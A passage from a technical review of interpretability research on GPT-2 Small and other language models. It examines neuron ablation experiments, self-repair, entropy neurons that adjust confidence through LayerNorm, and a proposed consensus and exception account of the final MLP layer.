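Several findings fit this. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the early single-word neurons extend the token vectors, and Knittel and Pfister found that the current token and its position largely determine the activations of first-layer neurons. Wang found that later layers still read the token vectors directly. The share of neurons whose input weights line up with the token vectors more than chance would predict, minus the share that line up less than chance would predict, is 88 percentage points in layer 11 and 8 in layer 0. If the first MLP layer adds to what the token vectors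 provide, damaging it would leave every later layer with poor information about which words are in the text.

The description is only approximate, because Gibson's neurons for Commonwealth English and computer code are also in the first layer and respond to hundreds of tokens of context.

A large effect from ablating a layer 0 neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has an interesting function. A neuron that helps distinguish "on" from "On" could affect every later computation that involves the word without being specific to any of them.

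### Neurons that feed the induction heads

Tests on ordinary text can also miss the effects of an ablation. Wang's experiment shows this by measuring the same ablation on ordinary text and on a task that the neurons should affect.

The task is to copy repeated tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "Harry", an induction head makes "Potter" more likely. Wang tested this with 32 prompts, each with a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict them only in the second block, by copying from the first. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second.

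GPT-2 Small's loss is 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40. (Guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens would cost only 10.8 nats. The model does worse than that on random tokens because it expects real text.)

Wang chose the neurons from their weights alone. For each neuron, the score measures how well its output weights line up with what the model's five main induction heads read from the residual stream:

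$$s_m = \sum_{h}\sum_{c}\frac{\|R_{h,c}\,w_m\|^2}{\|R_{h,c}\|_F^2\,\|w_m\|^2}$$

Here $w_m$ is the neuron's output weights and $R_{h,c}$ is the matrix through which head $h$ reads. The index $c$ specifies whether the influence is through the head's queries, its keys or the vectors it averages. $\|R\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. A neuron can't influence heads in its own layer or earlier layers, so the terms for those heads are zero. Each remaining term would average 1/768 for a random direction. The score divides by the length of the output weights so that a neuron doesn't rank highly just because it writes long vectors.

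Wang then replaced the top neurons' activations with their averages. Each control was a random set of neurons with as many in each layer as the top set. This matching was necessary because the top neurons are concentrated in layer 4.

| Neurons ablated | Induction gain destroyed | Random sets, median (maximum) | Loss increase on ordinary text | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% (0.2%) | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
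| 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% (2.0%) | 0.00 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% (0.9%) | 0.11 nats | 0.05 nats |

The top 1,000 neurons, 2.7% of the model's total, clearly matter for copying. The 19.5% drop amounts to 2.4 nats. If the first block's loss stays the same, the second block's loss rises from 0.21 to about 2.6 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 81% to about 7%.

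The same neurons differ much less from random ones on ordinary text. Ablating them raises the loss about twice as much as ablating random neurons, and the effect of the top 300 can't be distinguished from that of random neurons. Ordinary text contains repeated names and phrases, so some of the extra 0.06 nats for the top 1,000 may come from worse copying. Some may also come from losing the neurons' other functions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

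No single neuron or small group is responsible for the effect. The first 100 neurons account for 0.006 percentage points of induction gain each, the next 200 for 0.014 each and the last 700 for 0.023 each. These figures rise down the ranking, but they should fall if the neurons acted independently and the ranking were accurate. This suggests either that the ranking is rough or that the remaining neurons can compensate when a few are missing.

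Wang considers this a hard test for neurons because induction depends mostly on attention heads. Four of the five induction heads each rank among the three heads in their layer with the weakest connections from neurons.

The result in Pythia-160M is less convincing. Ablating the top 1,000 neurons destroyed 37.1% of the induction gain, compared with a median of 5.1% for random sets, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats. This roughly quadrupled perplexity, so the ablation damaged much more than copying. With 300 neurons, ablating the chosen set destroyed 4.2% of the gain, while ablating one of the five random sets destroyed 17.9%. If Wang had used only that random set as the control, the chosen neurons would have seemed less important than random ones.

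### Redundancy and self-repair

When several neurons have the same function, ablating them one at a time can greatly understate their importance. Suppose three neurons each raise the log-odds of the correct token by 2, and the log-odds would be −2 without any of them.

| Neurons left | Log-odds | Probability of correct token | Loss | Increase from the last removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 | |
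| 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 1.43 |

Ablating each of the three neurons separately raises the loss by 0.11 nats, so the three effects sum to 0.33. Ablating all three together raises it by 2.11 nats. No other component changes its output in response to the ablation here. The combined effect is larger than the sum only because the model has more support for the correct token than the prediction requires.

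Wang found a case of this among GPT-2 Small's attention heads. Using the connections in the weights, Wang identified 25 heads that belong to the same group as the five induction heads. One of the 25 is a head in layer 4 that attends to the previous token. Ablating it alone reduced the induction gain by 1.9%, and ablating the other 24 reduced it by 13.5%. Ablating all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%, almost five times the sum of the two. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the five main induction heads reduced the gain by only 4.7%, which on its own would suggest that they hardly matter, but ablating the whole group of 47 heads that contains them reduced it by 93.4%.

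Self-repair occurs when later parts of the model change their output after an ablation and partly compensate for it. Suppose a neuron adds 1.0 directly to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.4. Later components that responded to the ablation must have made up the other 0.6. Researchers have measured self-repair mainly in attention heads, and have found partial compensation in many later layers of several models. The amount varies widely between heads.

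Some neurons in GPT-2 Small connect directly to neurons in later layers, which could compensate when the earlier neuron is removed. Wang compared the output weights of each neuron with the input weights of every neuron in later layers, a total of 623 million pairs. The cosine between the two was at least 0.5 in absolute value for 2,066 pairs, while essentially none would exceed 0.23 by chance. The activations of these pairs are also more strongly correlated on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Removing one neuron can therefore directly change the activations of particular neurons in later layers. Wang did not test whether those changes reduce or increase the effect of the removal.

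Dropout may not fully explain why models learn self-repair. It randomly removes values during training and so rewards having a backup, but according to the forum exchange in Arora's comments, there are also backup heads in GPT-Neo, a model of similar size that was apparently trained without dropout. One suggestion there is that these heads may have other main functions and only happen to be useful when the usual heads are missing.

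Layer 11 is the last layer, so no later layer can compensate for ablating one of its neurons. Self-repair by later layers therefore can't explain why zeroing neuron 11.2123 barely changes perplexity, although other neurons in layer 11 might still duplicate its effect. After layer 11, only the final LayerNorm changes its scaling in response to the ablation, and it usually scales up the remaining output if the ablated neuron wrote a long vector.

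### Searching for neurons that break the model

Removing a few neurons does little in all these experiments on GPT-2 Small, but it can disable a large model if the neurons are chosen to do the most damage. A study presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would make perplexity rise drastically, and found that a handful was enough. With those neurons masked, Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored zero on all seven benchmarks, including a set of school maths problems on which it had scored 96%. Another benchmark, GPQA, consists of multiple-choice questions with four options. Random guessing would score about 25% on it, so a score of zero means that the model could no longer give a usable answer.

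A set of neurons chosen for the damage their ablation causes will always look more damaging than a random set. Even if the measured effects of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons were pure noise, the largest would be about four standard deviations above the average. A search therefore needs fresh text for the final measurement, and ideally a control chosen by the same search. This selection bias can make a small effect look slightly larger, but it can't make a model fail every benchmark, so the collapse is real.

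It is less clear that the critical neurons have a function in the usual sense. GPT-2 Small has a comparable weak point in its residual stream rather than its MLP neurons. Wang zeroed the two residual-stream coordinates with the largest typical values (138 and 447) throughout the model. This raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.2 nats, multiplying perplexity by about 67. Removing two random directions raised the loss by 0.1 nats.

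If those coordinates have large but fairly steady values, they are an extreme version of neuron A in the earlier example. The same may be true of the critical neurons in large models. A simple test would be to replace each one's value with its average. If the model kept working, it would have been relying on them for a constant rather than for information about the text.

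## Mediation analysis: neurons that change confidence through LayerNorm

A neuron in layer 11 can affect the prediction only through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, so an important one should raise or lower some tokens' logits. A few of the layer's neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly change any logit. This is odd because GPT-2 was trained with weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, so weights should stay large only if they lower the loss enough to offset the penalty.

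In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Across 100 factual prompts, each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that was nearly always among the layer's 100 most active. These neurons had very long output weight vectors, but their scores were spread unusually evenly over the vocabulary. Katz and Belinkov suggested that these neurons add a sort of constant bias to the residual stream, but did not test this with interventions.

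Gurnee and colleagues found another example by looking through the neurons with the longest weights in GPT2-medium-a. Most were uninteresting, and mainly fired on the marker that opens the text. The 15th longest, 23.945, had the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. When they forced its activation to higher values, the final LayerNorm's denominator rose dramatically and the prediction became less certain, but the rank of the correct token barely changed. They called it an entropy neuron, after the usual measure of uncertainty:

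$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Gurnee and colleagues warned that setting a neuron to chosen values doesn't show that the model uses the neuron that way on real text. Stolfo and colleagues studied whether it does, mostly in GPT-2 Small.

### How a longer vector makes the prediction less certain

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

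1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream, in directions that the unembedding almost ignores.
2. The residual stream gets longer, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number.
3. The parts of the residual stream that do affect the logits shrink, and the differences between logits shrink with them.
4. Softmax turns the smaller differences into a more even distribution.

Suppose the part of the residual stream that the unembedding reads has length 10, and the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length becomes $\sqrt{10^2 + 17.3^2} \approx 20$. LayerNorm's denominator is proportional to this length, so it doubles and the logits halve. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the result might look like this:

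| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before, if this token comes next | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 3.0 | 1.5 | 84% | 63% | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| snow | 1.0 | 0.5 | 11% | 23% | 2.17 | 1.46 |
| fog | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4% | 14% | 3.17 | 1.96 |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.91 nats. Raising the temperature when generating text has the same effect.

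Whether this helps depends on how accurate the original probabilities were. If they were exactly right, the average loss rises from 0.52 to 0.64 nats. If the model was overconfident and the three tokens actually come next 60%, 25% and 15% of the time, the average loss falls from 1.12 to 0.94 nats.

The example leaves out the shift $\beta$, which LayerNorm adds after the division. The part of each logit that comes from $\beta$ doesn't shrink, so the real effect is only approximately a change of temperature.

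### Directions that the unembedding almost ignores

To find candidates in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with long output weights and a low value of

$$\text{LogitVar}(w_{out}) = \mathrm{Var}_v\left(\frac{u_v\cdot w_{out}}{\|u_v\|\,\|w_{out}\|}\right)$$

Here $u_v$ is token $v$'s row of the unembedding, so the fraction is the cosine between that row and the neuron's output weights. LogitVar is the variance of this cosine over the vocabulary. It is 0 if the cosine is the same for every token, and 0.01 if the cosine is 0.1 for half the tokens and −0.1 for the other half. Dividing by the vectors' lengths prevents a neuron from scoring low just because its output weights are small.

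To see how a long vector can have so little effect on the 50,257 logits, Stolfo and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding. This splits the 768-dimensional residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how much a step in that direction changes the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to almost zero near index 755. The last dozen or so directions therefore form an effective null space, and the model can write to them with almost no direct effect on the logits.

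They measured how much of a neuron's output goes there with

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{\top} w_{out}\|}{\|w_{out}\|}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the 12 directions with the smallest singular values. A random vector would have a $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{12/768} = 0.125$, and a vector entirely inside the null space has a $\rho$ of 1. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the null space.

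Dropout may help create these directions. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. The version with dropout had generally smaller singular values, and the gap was widest for about the last ten. They suggest that dropout encourages redundant encoding, which leaves some directions in the unembedding little used. They didn't test whether the dropout version also had more entropy neurons.

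### Total and direct effects

Mediation analysis is a statistical method for splitting the effect of a cause according to the route it takes. A final-layer neuron has two routes to the output. It can change the logits through the vector it writes, or it can change LayerNorm's denominator and so rescale everything. To separate them, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated one neuron $i$ at a time, which changes the final residual stream from $x$ to $x^{-i}$. They then measured the loss twice, once normally and once with LayerNorm's denominator held at its original value. If $L(x, s)$ is the loss when the residual stream is $x$ and the denominator is $s$, the total and direct effects are

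$$\text{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(x, s_x) - L(x^{-i}, s_{x^{-i}})\big|, \qquad \text{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(x, s_x) - L(x^{-i}, s_x)\big|$$

The share of a neuron's total effect (TE) that goes through LayerNorm is $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$, where DE is the neuron's direct effect. For example, a neuron with a total effect of 0.010 nats and a direct effect of 0.002 nats has a share of 80%.

The test used 25,600 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. It compared six entropy neurons (11.584, 11.1611, 11.2123, 11.2378, 11.2870 and 11.2910) with 100 randomly selected neurons. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects were about the same. For the entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. LayerNorm accounted for roughly 80% of the effect of GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons.

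The random neurons are a weak control, because most of them probably have much shorter output weights and couldn't change the denominator much. Neurons with equally long weights outside the null space would have been a fairer comparison. But Stolfo and colleagues also plotted $\rho$ against LayerNorm's share for every neuron in the layer, and the neurons with the highest $\rho$ had the largest shares. This is stronger evidence for the null space explanation than the comparison with random neurons.

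Both effects use absolute values, so increases and decreases in loss don't cancel. Suppose "rain" comes next 71% of the time in the earlier example and "snow" 29%. Removing the neuron lowers the loss by 0.29 nats when "rain" comes next and raises it by 0.71 nats when "snow" does. The average loss barely changes, but the total effect is 0.41 nats. A neuron can therefore have a large total effect and almost no effect on perplexity. This is relevant to neuron 11.2123, which Balogh later labelled an exception handler.

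### Taking LayerNorm away

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by replacing its denominator with a fixed number, one layer at a time, while training the models further. GPT-2 Small needed only 300 steps of this training. Its loss on OpenWebText was 3.08 nats, compared with 3.01 for a control model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

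The same entropy neurons were still recognisable afterwards, with long output weight vectors and low LogitVar. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the top three with their means, using 1,000 passages of up to 512 tokens. This changed the loss noticeably in the original GPT-2 Small, less in the control model, and hardly at all in the model without LayerNorm. They give percentages for GPT-2 Medium, where removing all three from the original model lowered entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. Neither entropy nor loss changed in the version without LayerNorm.

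This is good confirmation, though it partly follows from arithmetic, because a neuron that writes only into the null space cannot affect the logits once the denominator is fixed. The experiment also shows that the neurons had no other important function and that 300 steps of training weren't enough to give them a new function.

The models without LayerNorm were overconfident, which fits the idea that entropy neurons normally reduce confidence. When Baroni and colleagues removed the top three entropy neurons from the GPT-2 Small control model, its entropy fell to that of the model without LayerNorm, about 2.785 nats. The two models' losses still differed by about 0.06 nats, so losing the effect of these neurons doesn't fully explain the difference between the models.

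The rescaling also affects other parts of the model. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, holding the final LayerNorm denominator fixed made estimates of their direct effects on the correct token's logit wrong by 49% on average. Entropy neurons are unusual because they have so little effect except through this rescaling.

### Hedging on ordinary text

Stolfo and colleagues looked most closely at neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. They reduced its activation to the mean wherever it was above the mean and left lower values unchanged. This procedure, which they call clipping, removes the neuron's bursts of activity without adding activity where there was little.

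The neuron slightly increased the loss on tokens that the model predicted correctly, but it limited the large losses on tokens where the model was confident and wrong. Stolfo and colleagues describe this trade-off as hedging. In one C4 passage, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", to make "Mesotherapy", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active there and reduced the loss from the mistake.

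Unlike the experiment with forced activations, this measures the effect of values that the neuron really takes. It still doesn't show that the neuron's activation depends on whether the model is about to be wrong. A neuron that flattened every confident prediction by the same amount would produce the same pattern, as the table with "rain" and "snow" shows.

### Repeated text

Repeated text is useful for studying hedging because induction heads make the model very confident that a sequence will continue as it did before. Stolfo and colleagues built many 200-token sequences, each by repeating 100 tokens from C4. On average, loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half. The activations of 11.584, 11.2123, 11.2378 and 11.2910 changed substantially, and the entropy neurons changed more than any other neurons in the final layer.

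They then clipped each neuron in the second half to its mean from the first half. Clipping 11.2378 lowered entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. Entropy is already low in the second half, so a 70% drop may be small in nats. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 raised entropy slightly, so in this setting these two "entropy neurons" had been making the model a little more confident.

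The effects were smaller in natural text. In 1,000 C4 passages that contained a repeated six-token phrase, neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, and clipping it lowered entropy by up to 20%.

Unlike the others, neuron 11.2870 fires strongly on the first few tokens of a repetition and then becomes less active. This could be useful because it is uncertain early on whether the text will keep repeating. If a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith" and the current token is "Mr.", the next name could be someone else's. After ten matching tokens, the model has much better reason to expect an exact copy.

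To check that induction heads drive these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues forced the heads to attend only to the marker at the start of the text, which effectively turns them off. Turning off head 1 of layer 5 cut the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Turning off either of two other induction heads alone made little difference, but turning off all three brought the neuron's activation close to its level on unrepeated text. Turning off comparable heads that don't do induction had little effect.

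In another test, they replaced the output of head 1 with its average over the repeated half. This removes information about which token to copy, but keeps any general signal that the text is repeating. The activation of 11.2378 fell only from about 9 to about 8, so most of the activation seems to depend on the general signal. But putting the same average output into the unrepeated half barely activated the neuron, so the activation must also depend on something else.

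The signal also seems to travel indirectly. The induction heads make a strong direct contribution to only one of the six neurons, 11.2870. Their direct connections to the other five are not especially strong, and their direct contributions often push the activation in the wrong direction. Head 8 of layer 11 and MLP layers 8 to 10 have strong direct effects and may relay the signal. Stolfo and colleagues call this part of their evidence preliminary and didn't work out the whole pathway.

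### How an entropy neuron can lower entropy

Gurnee and colleagues also found cases where raising an entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy, and concluded that the mechanism might be more complicated than the simple account.

One possible geometric explanation is that whether the neuron's vector lengthens the residual stream depends on what the stream already contains. The simple account assumes that it does lengthen it. Suppose the part that the unembedding reads has length 10, and the null space already contains a component of length 6 pointing against the neuron's output. The total length is then 11.7.

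| Neuron adds | What remains in the null space | Total length | Effect on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 11.7 | none |
| 6 | 0 | 10.0 | 17% larger |
| 12 | 6 | 11.7 | none |
| 18 | 12 | 15.6 | 25% smaller |

As its activation increases, the neuron first cancels the existing component and makes the model more confident, then makes the model less confident at higher activations. The same neuron could therefore have opposite effects on different tokens, or at different activations on the same token.

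There is some evidence that the null space does contain components to cancel. Gurnee and colleagues found a second neuron in GPT2-medium-a, 22.2882, whose output weights point almost opposite to those of 23.945, with a cosine of −0.886. Raising its activation reduced the LayerNorm denominator and lowered entropy, which is hard to explain unless the residual stream already had a component for it to cancel. They found a more dramatic pair in GPT2-small-a, and suggest that the model may have one or more general directions for uncertainty.

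The shift $\beta$ could also be responsible. Suppose the shift contributes logits of 3, 0 and 0 to three tokens, and the rest of the residual stream contributes 0, 3 and 0. The first two tokens are tied, and the entropy is 0.79 nats. Halving only the rest of the residual stream's contribution breaks the tie in favour of the first token and lowers the entropy to 0.62 nats. This would also change which token the model predicts, so it can't be common if entropy neurons rarely change the top prediction.

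Long output weights and a low LogitVar therefore identify neurons that can change the model's confidence, but whether they raise or lower it has to be measured on the text in question.

### Copying from context

Since neuron 11.2378 makes the model less certain while it copies, removing entropy neurons might make copying more common. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from memory, or give another answer. They replaced the entropy neurons' activations with their means and counted how often the type of answer changed, then did the same with 100 random sets of neurons for comparison.

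They conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying in several models, but the evidence from GPT-2 Small is weak. Ablating the neurons changed the type of only 0.3% of its answers, though this was more than for 98% of the random sets of neurons. Among answers that were neither copied nor from memory, 3.3% became copies, compared with 0.4% for random sets. The prompts were designed to create a conflict between the model's own knowledge and the context, but none of the answers from memory became copies, compared with 1.2% for random sets.

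The result also depends heavily on the replacement value:

| Replacement value | Answers that changed type in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.2% |
| Mean | 0.3% |
| Three standard deviations below the mean | 0.5% |
| Three standard deviations above the mean | 7.8% |
| Most common value | 93.8% |

(Tighidet and colleagues kept the two extreme values within each neuron's actual range.) The last figure probably counts against the neurons' proposed function, although it looks like strong support. The small overall change under mean ablation implies that the unaltered model copied on at least about nine prompts in ten. If 93.8% of answers then changed type, most must have changed from copying to something else. The neurons' function is not well established, because they suppress copying under one replacement value and seem necessary for it under another.

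Another follow-up, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), looked at chat models, whose confidence often differs from that of their base models. It found that largely the same final-layer neurons qualify as entropy neurons before and after post-training, with similar weights, and concluded that they can't explain the difference in confidence. This doesn't quite follow, because the paper compared only weights, and the same neurons could be more or less active after training. More recent work, such as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), studies the confidence that models express in words, which is different from the entropy of the next token.

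### Token frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by shifting its predictions toward overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that do this in Pythia-410M, whose training data is public. They ablated final-layer neurons while holding fixed the component of the logits along the log token frequency direction, much as they had earlier held LayerNorm's denominator fixed. Ablating some neurons had much less effect under this constraint, and the researchers called these token frequency neurons.

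One of them, 23.417, brings the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies when it is active. Oddly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that this works because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

GPT-2 Small also has token frequency neurons, and about 60% of their effect goes through token frequency. Stolfo and colleagues estimated the frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText. In this model, the entropy neurons changed the distance between the prediction and the token frequencies much more than the token frequency neurons did.

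## Whole-layer decomposition: the consensus and exception account of layer 11

Stolfo and colleagues selected a few neurons in layer 11 by their weights and worked out how they affect the prediction. Peter Balogh tried to account for the whole layer in two 2026 papers. In March, Balogh described seven "consensus neurons" that fire on most tokens and an "exception neuron", 11.2123, that fires mainly when the seven do not. In April, in *Darkness Visible*, Balogh named 19 more neurons and presented all 27 as a readable program for the layer.

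### Picking neurons by where a linear map fails

Without GELU, an MLP layer would be a linear map (one matrix multiplication plus a constant). Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, had already tested how well such a map can replace a real layer. Balogh ran 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through a model, recorded a layer's inputs and outputs, and fitted the matrix and constant that best reproduced the outputs. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 with its linear map raised perplexity by only about 2%, while replacing the last layer raised it by 12.3%.

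The effect of replacing the layer with a linear map varied from token to token, but the token's identity did not predict it. Balogh listed 221 tokens for which the linear map in layer 12 did badly on one set of Wikipedia articles. On other Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the old effects and the new ones was 0.04, and over a quarter of the listed tokens that reappeared did better with the linear map than with the full layer. Whether a token needs the full layer seems to depend on its context, and the layer's neurons are a natural place to look for signs of this.

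For layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, Balogh scored each token by how far the linear map misses the layer's real output:

$$d(x) = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - (Ax + b)\|$$

Here $A$ and $b$ are the fitted matrix and constant. The score is a distance between vectors, so a token can score high even if the error would barely change the prediction. Balogh then looked for the neurons whose firing rates differ most between badly fitted and well fitted tokens. Neuron 11.2123 stood out because it fires on most of the worst-fitted tokens and almost none of the best-fitted ones.

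This way of choosing neurons favours those that rarely change state and have long output weight vectors, because they produce large errors when they do change, whether or not they have a special role in the layer. Suppose a neuron's input to GELU is usually between 2 and 4. GELU returns such inputs almost unchanged, so a linear map reproduces the neuron well. If the input drops to −2 on a few tokens, the neuron outputs about −0.05, but a map fitted to the usual tokens predicts something close to −2. The error is about twice the length of the neuron's output weight vector.

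### Seven consensus neurons and one exception neuron

The consensus neurons are 11.2, 11.1245, 11.1831, 11.2361, 11.2460, 11.2600 and 11.2928. Balogh counted how many of them fired on each of about 500,000 tokens from WikiText-103. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which Balogh set the entire layer's output to zero.

| Consensus neurons firing | Share of tokens | How often 11.2123 fires | Average length of the layer's output | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
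|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

Neuron 11.2123 fires less with each additional consensus neuron that fires. The seven consensus neurons are also all silent together much more often than they would be if they fired independently. On average, 5.2 of them fire on each token. Independent neurons with that average would all be silent on at most 35 of the 500,000 tokens, but Balogh found 11,358 such tokens.

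Balogh repeated the count with 1,000 random sets of neurons, and none matched the gradient in the firing rate of neuron 11.2123. Balogh reports that this rate varied by less than 2 percentage points in an untrained copy of the model, compared with about 94 in the trained model.

A second measure, mutual exclusivity, did much worse. Balogh describes 11.2123 and the consensus neurons as 93–98% mutually exclusive, meaning that they seldom fire on the same token, but 220 of the 1,000 random sets scored higher. Because 11.2123 fires on only about 11% of tokens, it can't often fire on the same token as any other neuron, so the exclusivity figure is not good evidence of a special relationship.

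The gradient is much stronger evidence, though the selection method probably helped produce it. Balogh chose 11.2123 because it fires on badly fitted tokens and the seven because they fire less on those tokens, so some opposition between them was almost guaranteed. Random neurons were not selected this way, so a stricter control would draw its sets from neurons with equally large shifts in firing rate.

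Balogh describes the selection differently in the April paper. There, a consensus neuron has to fire on over 75% of tokens, respond very differently to different classes of token, and write in roughly the direction of the layer's average output on high-consensus tokens. The last condition is a bit circular, because finding the high-consensus tokens requires knowing the consensus neurons first.

Balogh also gave each of the seven a linguistic label, such as "clausal continuation" for 11.2 and "concrete reference" for 11.2600. These neurons fire on 79–91% of tokens, so the tokens on which they don't fire are more informative. Neuron 11.2600 fires on currencies, dates and names, but rarely on abstract adjectives such as "natural" and "social". Balogh had warned in March that such labels come from inspecting tokens after the fact and need an independent check.

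Balogh's larger claim is that these neurons work like switches, so it mostly matters whether they fire, not how strongly. As evidence, Balogh tested whether a simple classifier could identify the worst-fitted quarter of tokens from the activity of eight neurons. It was right 79.2% of the time when given only which neurons fired, and 78.8% when given their exact activations. However, always answering "well fitted" would be right 75% of the time, so there was little accuracy to lose by reducing the activations to on or off. Exact activations did help predict the length of the layer's output, explaining 36% of the variance compared with 22% for the on-off version.

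### Removing the layer and removing the neuron

Layer 11 is the last layer, so its output at one token affects only the prediction made from that token, which makes the perplexity test easy to interpret. Consensus predicts how much the layer matters, since removing the layer raises perplexity by 43.3% (0.36 nats per token) where no consensus neurons fire and by 10.1% (0.10 nats per token) where all seven do.

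These figures are averages within each group, and the groups differ a lot in size. Multiplying each group's rise in loss by its number of tokens gives its contribution to the total rise. Tokens with no consensus neurons firing contribute only about 5%, and tokens with at least five firing contribute about 61%. The layer therefore provides most of its total benefit when consensus holds, even though it helps more per token when consensus fails.

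With the layer in place, the model's perplexity is 5.4 where no consensus neurons fire and 39.5 where all seven do, so it is also hard to describe the exceptional tokens simply as the difficult ones. Balogh's explanation is that the first group consists of function words, such as "the" and "to", whose continuations are highly predictable. That seems doubtful for "the", since almost any noun can follow it.

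Zeroing 11.2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every consensus level, and forcing it on where all seven consensus neurons fire had no measurable effect. Balogh therefore calls the neuron diagnostic rather than causal. Its activation is a good guide to which kind of token the layer is processing.

Part of this follows from the architecture, because 11.2123 can't turn other neurons in its layer on or off and no later layer receives its output. That output does have some effect, since Stolfo and colleagues classify 11.2123 as an entropy neuron, but it barely changes the average loss.

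### The 27 named neurons

In April, Balogh looked at which other neurons fire when the exception neuron, 11.2123, is strongly active. Its activations have two peaks, one near 0.3 and one above 1.5. Balogh put the cutoff at 1.0, near the low point between them, and 11.3% of tokens exceed it. The "exception handler" consists of 20 neurons, including 11.2123, grouped into three tiers by how often they fire on those tokens. Balogh then set each tier to zero and measured perplexity on 204,800 tokens.

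| Tier | Neurons | Proposed function | Share of output norm on exception tokens | Change in perplexity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Pushes the prediction towards words such as "the" and "and" | 54% | +0.2% (0.1 to 0.4) |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates and repair split words | 23% | +1.3% (0.9 to 1.7) |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% (−0.6 to −0.1) |
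| All three | 20 | | | +2.1% (1.6 to 2.5) |

The Core writes by far the longest vectors, but removing it barely changes overall perplexity. This is partly because removal raises perplexity by 2.4% at low consensus but lowers it by 0.4% at high consensus, where there are far more tokens. Balogh compares the Core to a constant offset that the rest of the residual stream already supplies. Zero ablation tends to exaggerate the importance of neurons that act like constants, so this small effect is quite convincing evidence that the model can do without the Core on ordinary text.

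Removing the Differentiators harms the model about six times as much as removing the Core, although they produce less than half as much output. Removing the Specialists slightly improves the model. Balogh suggests that they fire at boundaries where the next token is unpredictable, and that the words they promote often turn out to be wrong. The effects of removing each tier separately add up to 1.2%, compared with 2.1% for removing everything at once, so the tiers partly compensate for one another.

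Removing these 20 neurons raises the loss by 0.020 nats per token. Removing the whole layer raised it by 0.156 nats in the March test, which used the same kind of text, so the 20 neurons account for roughly an eighth of the layer's effect. That is a lot for 0.65% of the layer's neurons, but most of the effect comes from the roughly 3,040 neurons that Balogh could not interpret. Balogh also compares the tiers only with one another, not with random sets of ordinary neurons that write equally long vectors.

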